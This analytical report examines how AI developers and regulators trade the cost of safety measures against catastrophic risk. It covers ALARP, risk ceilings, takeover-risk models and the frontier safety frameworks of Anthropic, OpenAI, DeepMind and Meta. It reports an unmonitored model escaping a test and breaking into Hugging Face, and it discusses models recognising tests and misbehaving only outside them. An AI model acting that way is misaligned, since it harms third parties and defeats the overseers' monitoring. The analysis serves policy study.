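Neither measure is better for losses of every size, but the second prevents more expected loss under any cap above about $20 billion, so people who disagree widely about the cap can still agree to choose it. They can't agree on how much to pay for it, because at $1 billion a year it costs almost twice what it saves under the lower cap and a twentieth of what it saves under the higher one. A developer can use a ranking to decide which measures to buy first, but needs another way to set its budget.

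## Gross disproportion and fixed limits on risk

British safety law gives cost less weight than the cost-benefit limit does. A company must keep paying for protection well past the point where costs equal benefits, and above a certain level of risk its costs hardly count.

The first of these requirements goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road gave way. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only after showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board lost because it had not made this comparison.

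The rule is now known as ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, a company accused of doing too little has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This matters most when evidence is weak. If nobody can tell whether a monitoring tool lowers the risk of disaster by 1 in 6 million or 1 in 60 million, its supporters cannot justify it under an ordinary cost-benefit rule, but under ALARP the uncertainty counts against the developer.

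The Act's main enforcer is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands, with these figures for members of the public:

| Band | Yearly risk of death | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | None, barring exceptional reasons: the company reduces the risk or stops |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | Excuses a company only if grossly disproportionate |
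| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Regulators seldom ask for more |

British nuclear regulation uses the same two figures, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical hazards, traces the bands to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. A copy hosted by ONR, the nuclear regulator, explains that other industries adopted the approach but not always the same limits, since people tolerate some hazards more readily than others. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but said it did not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

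### How much more ALARP requires

Suppose a measure would prevent two deaths. At £2 million per death, close to the value British government appraisals used in the early 2020s, its benefit is £4 million. If costs become grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the company has to buy the measure at any price up to £12 million. Raising the threshold to ten times the benefit raises that limit to £40 million.

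HSE has no official factor. The figures its guidance usually mentions come from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Measure B in the leak example cost three times what it saved, so a factor of 3 would put it on the boundary.

A factor of 10 doesn't multiply the whole safety budget by ten, because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Take the Gordon-Loeb example in which a firm starts with an expected loss of $5 million, and multiply the benefit of each dollar by the factor:

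| Disproportion factor | Required spending | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cost-benefit limit) | $1.24 million | $2.24 million |
| 3 | $2.87 million | $1.29 million |
| 10 | $6.07 million | $0.71 million |

In the last row the firm spends more than the entire loss it started with, which no cost-benefit rule would require. One can defend the excess as a margin for error in the estimates, or because the firm profits from a risk that other people bear. It also allows for the risk aversion that premise 1 leaves out. But a factor of 10 has the same effect as valuing a life at £20 million instead of £2 million, so ALARP still depends on premise 4, that every loss has a price.

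### Infinite severity and good practice

Safety engineers use ALARP when they write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI developers should write safety cases as the nuclear and aerospace industries do. They acknowledge that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in the risk assessment "would appear to be infinite". They argue that ALARP eases this problem because it allows a company to deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

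ALARP's gross disproportion test can't limit spending on measures against unbounded harms. If the benefit of a measure is infinite, three times the benefit is infinite too, and no finite cost is disproportionate to it. A very large finite loss causes nearly the same problem. Eight billion deaths at £2 million each come to £16 quadrillion, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth £16 billion, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises that to £160 billion. ALARP therefore raises a spending limit that was already too high to be useful.

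Feakins and colleagues could better reply that inspectors rarely calculate the ratio. They mostly ask whether a company follows good practice, meaning the standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* treats relevant good practice as the minimum and allows inspectors to accept it where the law requires ALARP. A factory owner who fits the standard guard to a machine doesn't need to estimate the monetary value of preventing a hand injury. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* notes that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. Companies must adopt every reasonably practicable option, and can't choose a much cheaper one that protects people less.

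According to METR's comparison of their policies, frontier AI developers commonly test for dangerous capabilities, filter requests and restrict access to weights. No regulator has judged these measures to be enough, so they are common practice but not good practice in this sense. Companies under the same competitive pressure may all do too little. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) faulted developers' frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Feakins and colleagues themselves list the lack of standards among the most significant challenges for AI safety cases.

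Their reply is therefore weakest for frontier AI, where they need it most. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves the detailed ALARP guidance for two situations: unusual work with no established good practice, and work that could end in disaster. Frontier AI fits both. A company that can't point to a standard has to argue from the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it, which brings back the problem of infinite harm.

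ALARP works better for machine learning with bounded harms. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) applied it to a model that inspects X-ray images of welds. They tested the model on 246 images to estimate how often it missed each kind of defect, then combined those rates with the costs of inspection, repair and failure. For 100 images of welds with one serious defect, they found that further testing would be worth at most £5,107, and they treated the risk as ALARP once testing cost more than it was worth. This is a plain cost-benefit limit, and a gross disproportion factor of 3 would have raised it to £15,321. The method works here because people know what a failed weld costs and have plenty of welds to test.

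### Meeting a limit as cheaply as possible

In the highest of HSE's three bands, unlike the middle one, the company has to bring the risk below a fixed limit, and nobody has to estimate the cost of the harm.

American nuclear law has a similar rule. The Atomic Energy Act requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. It may consider cost when it seeks safety beyond that level, where its own rules require the improvement to be substantial and to justify the expense. If a plant can reach adequate protection in several ways, the operator may generally choose the cheapest.

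That last choice is an example of cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way of meeting a target. If $C$ is the cost of a set of measures, $P$ the chance of catastrophe that remains and $\bar{P}$ the limit, the developer solves

$$\min C \quad \text{subject to} \quad P \le \bar{P}$$

The size of the loss doesn't appear. Suppose that a developer faces a 1% chance of catastrophe, may not exceed 0.1%, and can choose among three packages:

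| Package | Cost | Remaining chance | Cost-benefit analysis prefers it if the catastrophe costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | Less than $62.5 billion |
| Light | $0.5 billion | 0.2% | $62.5 billion to $1.25 trillion |
| Medium | $2 billion | 0.08% | $1.25 trillion to $10 trillion |
| Heavy | $5 billion | 0.05% | More than $10 trillion |

Under the limit, the developer buys the medium package whatever the catastrophe would cost, whereas cost-benefit analysis requires it to choose a row in the last column first, which it can't do for a harm without a ceiling. A fixed limit therefore gives a usable budget when premise 5 fails.

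The limit can lead the developer to spend too much or too little on safety. If the catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the developer wastes money by buying the medium package instead of the light one. If it would cost $50 trillion, the developer should buy the heavy package, but the limit gives it no reason to spend the extra $3 billion. The British system addresses underspending by requiring that risks below the limit also be ALARP.

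Choosing a limit also implies a price for the catastrophe. A regulator who knows the costs in the table and chooses a limit of 0.1% acts as if the catastrophe would cost between $1.25 trillion and $10 trillion. If the regulator could choose from a continuous range of limits, the implied price would be exactly the cost of the last reduction in risk divided by the size of that reduction. Someone who thought extinction infinitely bad could not accept any limit above zero. A limit therefore spares the developer from pricing the harm, but whoever sets it still has to decide how much safety to give up for the benefits of AI.

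### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call such a limit a risk threshold. One example is a rule that a model may not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They distinguish it from a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do, and a compute threshold, which limits the computing power used to train it. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative about danger.

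They argue that a risk threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize a profitable model's risk as acceptable once the model is ready. In their view, a threshold also helps the company divide its safety resources consistently among different dangers, and it avoids fixing particular safeguards too early, because the company can replace a safeguard with a better one as long as the risk stays below the threshold.

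The main argument against fixed limits on risk is that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. A company that has to stay below a number also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mostly indirectly. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which model capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. Day to day, it would check its models for those capabilities. Risk estimates should not be the sole basis for a decision until they improve.

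This is sensible, but it only moves the uncertainty. If a company's estimate of how a capability leads to deaths is wrong by a factor of 100, the capability threshold derived from it will also be wrong, and staff who see only the capability test may never notice.

Koessler and colleagues also list three choices involved in setting a threshold: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to consider the cost of safety measures, and how to handle uncertainty in both. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make these choices. Cost-benefit analysis is meant to settle the first two, so a fixed limit changes when they are made and who makes them.

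### The collider and the meaning of a small number

Physicists faced an extreme version of this problem in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter on Earth into strange matter. Two groups of physicists bounded the risk using astronomical evidence, such as the Moon's survival through billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays. One group put the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 50 million.

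The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2000), objected that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone sounds much safer than it is. With six billion people alive at the time, it meant an expected loss of 120 lives, and few governments would approve a physics experiment expected to kill that many people. The other group's most cautious bound allowed an expected loss of 60,000. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with regulators' limits on radiation hazards, the yearly risk should be no higher than about 1 in $10^{15}$, even if future generations count for nothing.

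These figures were upper bounds, and the group with the higher bound also had theoretical reasons for thinking the disaster very unlikely. Kent argued that the bounds alone should not have reassured anyone. A limit that suits an accident with a few victims can't simply be applied to one that kills everybody.

HSE's own rules lead to a similar result. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE did not extend this to extinction, but if the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be 1 in 800 billion a year.

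No one can observe such a frequency, but engineers work with limits nearly as strict. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Manufacturers show by calculation that they meet this limit, combining the failure rates of separate parts. If each of three independent systems fails once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours on average.

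The method assumes that safeguards fail independently. Suppose that three safeguards on an AI model each miss one attack in 1,000, but that 1% of the attacks that beat the first safeguard exploit a weakness shared by all three. The chance that an attack gets through is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the figure obtained by multiplying the three miss rates. A model's ability to recognise tests and misbehave only outside them would be such a shared weakness. The collider's defenders could also cite a natural experiment that had run for billions of years, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

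### Precaution and minimax regret

If probabilities are this hard to estimate, a decision-maker might prefer a rule that doesn't use them. Under the precautionary principle, people should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the principle are useless because precautions have dangers too. For example, a ban on a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease the medicine would treat.

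A more exact rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls this a terrible idea for most regulation, since it can mean giving up large and likely benefits to avoid a remote harm. But he finds it attractive in some cases, including those where nobody can assign probabilities to a catastrophe. He adds two qualifications, both relevant to AI. The case for maximin weakens if removing the danger is very expensive, or if it also removes the chance of an extraordinary benefit, which he calls a miracle.

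Maximin also has trouble with a disaster that might happen whatever one does. Suppose that delaying a model costs $10 billion and a catastrophe costs $10 trillion. All losses are in billions of dollars:

| | Model is harmless | Delay prevents a catastrophe | Catastrophe happens either way | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,990 |
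| Delay | 10 | 10 | 10,010 | 10,010 | 10 |

Under maximin, the developer should release the model, because in the worst case nobody can stop the catastrophe and delay adds $10 billion to the loss. Minimax regret instead selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances. Delay can cause at most $10 billion of regret and release can cause $9,990 billion, so under this rule the developer should delay.

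That answer reverses if delay might also allow a careless rival to cause a catastrophe that an early release would have prevented. The greatest regret from delay is then $10,010 billion, slightly more than the greatest regret from release, so release becomes the choice under minimax regret. This holds even if the rival's catastrophe is a thousand times less likely than the one that delay prevents. People who distrust probabilities still have to decide which possibilities are serious enough to include, which is itself a judgement about probability. If the harm is unbounded, both regrets may be infinite, and minimax regret then gives no answer.

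### A ceiling of 1% a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, contains the most specific risk limit proposed for frontier AI. Its preferred long-term scheme would forbid each company from incurring more than a set level of existential risk per month, such as 1%. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates.

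A company could then choose how to stay below the ceiling. It could develop models more slowly, use a safer but less efficient design, or withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor to itself. A rule that only slows research doesn't reward the last two. The AI Futures Project counts this freedom among the scheme's advantages over fixed limits on computing power. Another is that the scheme would slow development most in the later stages, when going too fast is most dangerous.

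The 1% figure comes from the worked example that Gan's paper on computing power also used. In that example, a full-speed takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the ceiling in place, the United States could lower that risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk is about 0.95% per company per month. If the safety work stretches the period to 30 months, the monthly limit per company falls to 0.57%. If all three companies ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total risk would be about 60%.

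The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation limit. Converted to an hourly rate, the threshold of 1% a month is about 14,000 times the risk that aviation allows for the loss of one aircraft. If a takeover killed everyone, three companies at the threshold would expose each person to a 30% annual risk of death, about 3,000 times the level HSE considers unacceptable for the public. Barring exceptional reasons, HSE would tell such an industry to stop, regardless of whether further safety measures were affordable.

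The exceptional reason here is competition with China. The 1% is the AI Futures Project's guess at the lowest risk that America could reach alone without losing its lead, and the Project would loosen the limit if China sped up and tighten it if China regulated too. The Project therefore weighs risk against the loss of that lead when it sets the limit. This doesn't make the proposal unreasonable, since a limit may save nobody if it causes a less careful country to build the same AI first. But the 1% reflects what seems achievable, rather than a level of risk that people have agreed to bear.

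Risk is also hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a monthly risk is below 1% would take about 300 months without a catastrophe, or more than eight years at each of three companies. Assessors therefore have to rely on judgement, and how they combine their judgements can decide the outcome. If three assessors put a company's risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the company fails on their average of 3.7%, but their median of 1% is exactly at the limit. The Project also expects companies to press assessors for low numbers, and worries that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. It notes that METR's existing reviews of developers contain no quantitative risk estimates.

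Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes having AI models read each lab's code, training runs and research notes. The models would then forecast specific events one to twelve months ahead, such as a biological disaster if the lab releases a model. Regulators could check the accuracy of such forecasts on smaller events that happen often enough to measure it. A good record on minor incidents would still be weak evidence that the models can forecast a catastrophe that has never occurred.

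### When a ceiling and a deadline conflict

Even if assessors could measure the risk perfectly, a government might be unable to keep both the ceiling and its lead over a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when it can do both, using the same kind of takeoff model as in his paper on computing power. The ceiling limits the combined monthly risk of catastrophe from all companies to 4.9%, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The deadline allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so the whole period may last at most 30 months.

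The outcome depends on how much safety a month of research produces, which nobody has measured. As in his earlier paper, Gan's baseline is the productivity at which a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He then asks how far below this baseline productivity can fall before the two promises conflict:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a risk of catastrophe 57 times the ceiling. (Gan measures risk as a rate, which can exceed 100% a month.)
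2. Safety research therefore has to cut the danger by a factor of 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.
3. At the baseline productivity, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total.
4. Only 30 months are available. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57% of the baseline, no policy can keep both promises.

In symbols, the time needed is at least

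$$T \ge \frac{\ln\left[h(1)/\bar{c}\right]}{a\,m}$$

where $h(1)$ is the danger of operating the final model without safety knowledge, $\bar{c}$ the ceiling, $a$ the productivity relative to the baseline and $m$ the fastest possible monthly growth of knowledge at the baseline, about 0.236.

Stricter ceilings soon become impossible to meet. With the same numbers, a ceiling ten times lower requires at least 27 months and productivity at 90% of the baseline. A ceiling below 0.235% a month for the whole industry fails on the first day, because the model the labs start with is more dangerous than that. The labs would have to switch it off, which Gan's model does not include as an option, so a limit anywhere near the aviation standard would amount to a ban.

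Meeting the 57% condition doesn't guarantee success, because a lab also needs computing power to develop its models. Gan therefore constructs a policy in which the lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then carries out the development it would have done at full speed, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy succeeds.

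| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it works | Customer services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spare computing power to safety | 69% of baseline | 13% | 8% |
| Cheapest policy of this type at the baseline | 100% | 4.1% | 8% |

At full speed the chance is 75%. The 13% loss falls entirely in the first 30 months, when customers get no service, and they get full service afterwards. Gan assumes that the lab's computing power doubles every six months throughout, but it is unclear who would pay for that while the lab has no sales. Even the policy with the smallest overall loss removes about half of the services in the first two years. The policy also relies on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, the lab needs above-baseline productivity.

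The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. At full speed, the labs exceed the monthly risk ceiling after about 13 months, and a pause that starts later can't undo the breach. In one version of the model, safety research triples in productivity as AI models improve, and half of the early knowledge fades. A 12-month pause then lowers total risk most if it starts after about nine months. But with a looser ceiling of 15% a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep every month below the ceiling, because earlier ones leave the final models too dangerous. The best start date for keeping monthly risk below a ceiling can therefore differ from the best one for lowering total risk.

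A monthly ceiling on risk only weakly limits the total. Labs that held their monthly risk at exactly 4.9% for 30 months would run a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policies carry far less total risk because their monthly risk reaches the ceiling only at the end. He notes that a budget for total risk over the whole period would limit it directly.

Regulators could instead fix how labs divide their computing power, which auditors can check more easily than risk. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Such a rule makes development dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on risk does the reverse. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12 if safety research is half as productive as the baseline. If safety research produces nothing, a version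 of the computing rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because labs spend longer at each dangerous level.

As Gan says, most of these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Lowering the 75% to 25% or even 5% doesn't change the 57% and 69% if the ceiling falls in the same proportion, because the labs still have to cut the danger by the same factor. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would change what a government can promise. If a government could rule out any productivity below the baseline, rather than only values below 69%, it could keep both promises at less than a third of the five-year cost.

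## How developers' frameworks and the law weigh cost against risk

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safety measures. Neither company has set itself a numerical ceiling such as 1% a month, and these policies rarely mention money. When the frameworks let a company skip a stricter measure, it is usually because competitors aren't taking it either.

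### Anthropic's pledge to pause and what replaced it

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came close to setting a risk limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels, attached safety measures to each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. This commitment applied regardless of what a pause would cost. But Anthropic never defined "adequate" with a number, so it could change the limit by rewriting the measures.

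Anthropic did so more than once. In May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking a model's filters than by stealing the model, and that few employees were capable of stealing it. These reasons concern the marginal benefit of the protection, although the policy was supposed to work as a limit.

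On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contains the pledge. It now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. For the most dangerous models, those recommendations include a strong argument that not even a government's hackers could steal the weights and cause a catastrophe with them. An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in relation to competitors:

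| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
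| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if using AI to do AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The first two commitments therefore don't apply to weaker models, however dangerous they are in other ways.

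The first commitment limits risk only while Anthropic keeps its lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to contain the risk, it could resume after about four months with a third of the work undone. Cost matters directly in the third commitment, but Anthropic compares its cost with the competitor's, not with the benefit. A measure that costs Anthropic $20 million and a competitor $10 million might fall outside the commitment even if it prevented $1 billion of expected loss.

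The appendix makes no commitment for a close race against careless rivals, the situation that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. In cases the appendix leaves out, a pause is at Anthropic's discretion. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" one, and its six-week delay of pretraining shows that it sometimes acts on that statement.

Anthropic also has to weigh benefits. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This test compares totals, like the one that passed measures A and B as a package in the leak example. A model with $100 billion of benefits and $20 billion of expected harm would pass without a $1 billion measure that would halve the harm, even though that measure is clearly worth buying. The test can stop a model whose risks outweigh its benefits, but it doesn't determine how much Anthropic should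 spend on making a good model safer.

If Anthropic believes that the AI industry as a whole poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, the report must compare those models with competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. This makes the argument harder to use, but people inside the company still decide whether it holds.

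### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

Until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The framework it adopted that month requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a limit it does not quantify. Models with High capability need these safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development. An internal group recommends safeguards and tries to keep them "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk, which is a form of cost-effectiveness analysis.

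OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not remove them, so it is narrower than Fortune's description of OpenAI as willing to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

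Cost-benefit reasoning supports the clause for some harms. If anyone can get instructions for a dangerous pathogen from a rival's model, a filter on OpenAI's model adds little benefit. But a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company does the same damage regardless of what rivals sell, so a rival's poor containment doesn't reduce the benefit of OpenAI's own containment. The clause covers both kinds of danger, so OpenAI would have to rely on the condition about overall risk to distinguish them.

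The requirement to stay more protective than the rival keeps developers from lowering their safeguards endlessly in response to one another. The least careful developer can't use the clause, since it is not more protective than anyone. But if three developers had safeguards worth 10, 6 and 2 on some scale, the first two could both drop to just above 2 and still meet the requirement, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all three.

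Which safeguards OpenAI must implement can also depend on how the framework's wording is interpreted. Safety experts claimed in February 2026 that the company had skipped required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when that capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods. The framework uses those words in its description of the danger, but the list of required safeguards next to it contains no such condition, which favours the critics' reading. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seem to have met even OpenAI's condition.

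### OpenAI's revision after the Hugging Face breach

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training or test run in which models used tools. Constantin reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored. Targeting expensive protection at the greatest risks is sensible in principle, but here OpenAI had misjudged where the danger was.

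The framework's rule for Critical models was stricter than its rules for High ones. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of projects involving Astra or cyber research were still waiting to meet the new security standard.

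OpenAI did not stop everything, because some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements. This satisfied the halt rule only if those requirements amounted to the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI was writing them while it applied them. The rule did interrupt work. OpenAI wrote that the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it accepted this without publishing a comparison with the expected loss. In this case the framework worked more like a risk limit than a cost-benefit limit.

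OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" its framework, but it was still applying the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) before continuing it. OpenAI was then working on a framework to codify this. By November it had introduced safety cases and was holding back models that needed more time, and it conceded that these requirements slow its releases.

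OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists mainly to satisfy regulators. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it judges that risk in light of safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". The framework covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far less than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's other framework. Its test for accepting risk contains no exception for when rivals are careless. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, so uncertainty counts against release, as it does under ALARP.

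### The clauses side by side

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind similarly argued that some measures lose much of their value to society unless all developers of comparable models apply them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reasoning applies well to the theft of weights, since a thief who finds one company well guarded can try another, but much less well to a company's control over its own models.

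Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, commits the company to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this rule, the framework's strictest, depend on what else is available to an attacker, so a model that makes an attack easier doesn't trigger it if the attacker could have carried out the attack anyway.

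| Date | Developer | Clause | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if adequate measures are not ready | Risk limit |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption may depend on what other developers adopt | Comparison with rivals |
| February 2025 | Meta | Stop if a model uniquely enables a catastrophe that Meta can't mitigate | Risk limit, relative to what already exists |
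| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise severe harm | Risk limit without a number |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may fall if a rival lacks comparable ones | Comparison with rivals |
| Since February 2026 | Anthropic | Explain whether benefits justify risks | Cost-benefit test of the total |
| Since February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay while clearly ahead | Risk limit that ends with the lead |
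| Since February 2026 | Anthropic | Match safer rivals | Comparison with rivals, partly conditional on cost |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | No deployment above acceptable risk | Risk limit at a level OpenAI chooses |

None of these clauses sets a cost-benefit limit on each additional amount spent. Developers mostly weigh costs earlier, when they choose what counts as adequate, sufficient or acceptable.

### What Anthropic tells investors

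Anthropic had to explain this approach to investors, who expect a return, in its prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic says it can't assure investors that it will achieve this purpose or that its efforts against catastrophic risk will succeed.

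The draft that Reuters reviewed in September covered finances in more detail. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Alongside its warning about unclear returns, it wrote that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. These statements are compatible because a company can expect a return that it can't estimate. But if the market always rewarded safety, Anthropic would never have to choose between its purpose and its profit. The choice is hard when customers would never notice a safety measure, and investors can't tell from a general statement of purpose how much profit the company would give up for one.

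Anthropic can easily afford more safety research. Zvi reports from the prospectus that it held $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of June. At the earlier rough estimate of $440 million a quarter, that would pay for the computing power in its safety research for more than 70 years. But the Los Angeles Times notes that Anthropic owes much of what it has committed to computing power whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of the money is therefore not free for safety research, and the company couldn't easily afford a year without new models.

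Zvi also reads the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's strictest safety commitments begin at almost the same point, when its models can automate research. Anthropic would therefore have the most to lose from keeping them just when they first applied.

Ordinary shareholders can't force the company to spend either more or less on safety, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The trust can elect a majority of the board, but according to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders were no longer committed to safety.

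The September draft left out Anthropic's spending on safety research, and the copy of the public filing that Zvi read still had some blank financial figures. Without the safety spending figure, investors can't compare it with revenue or with earlier years. Even with it, they couldn't tell how much the last dollar spent improved safety.

### The estimates that developers publish

Developers' published evidence is far from supporting a cost-benefit calculation. For example, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was "very low", based partly on a survey of how staff used the model.

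METR reviewed that section in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The overall argument did not account for the chance that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

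METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, drawing on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion therefore held up, but its analysis was too weak to justify the decision at the time.

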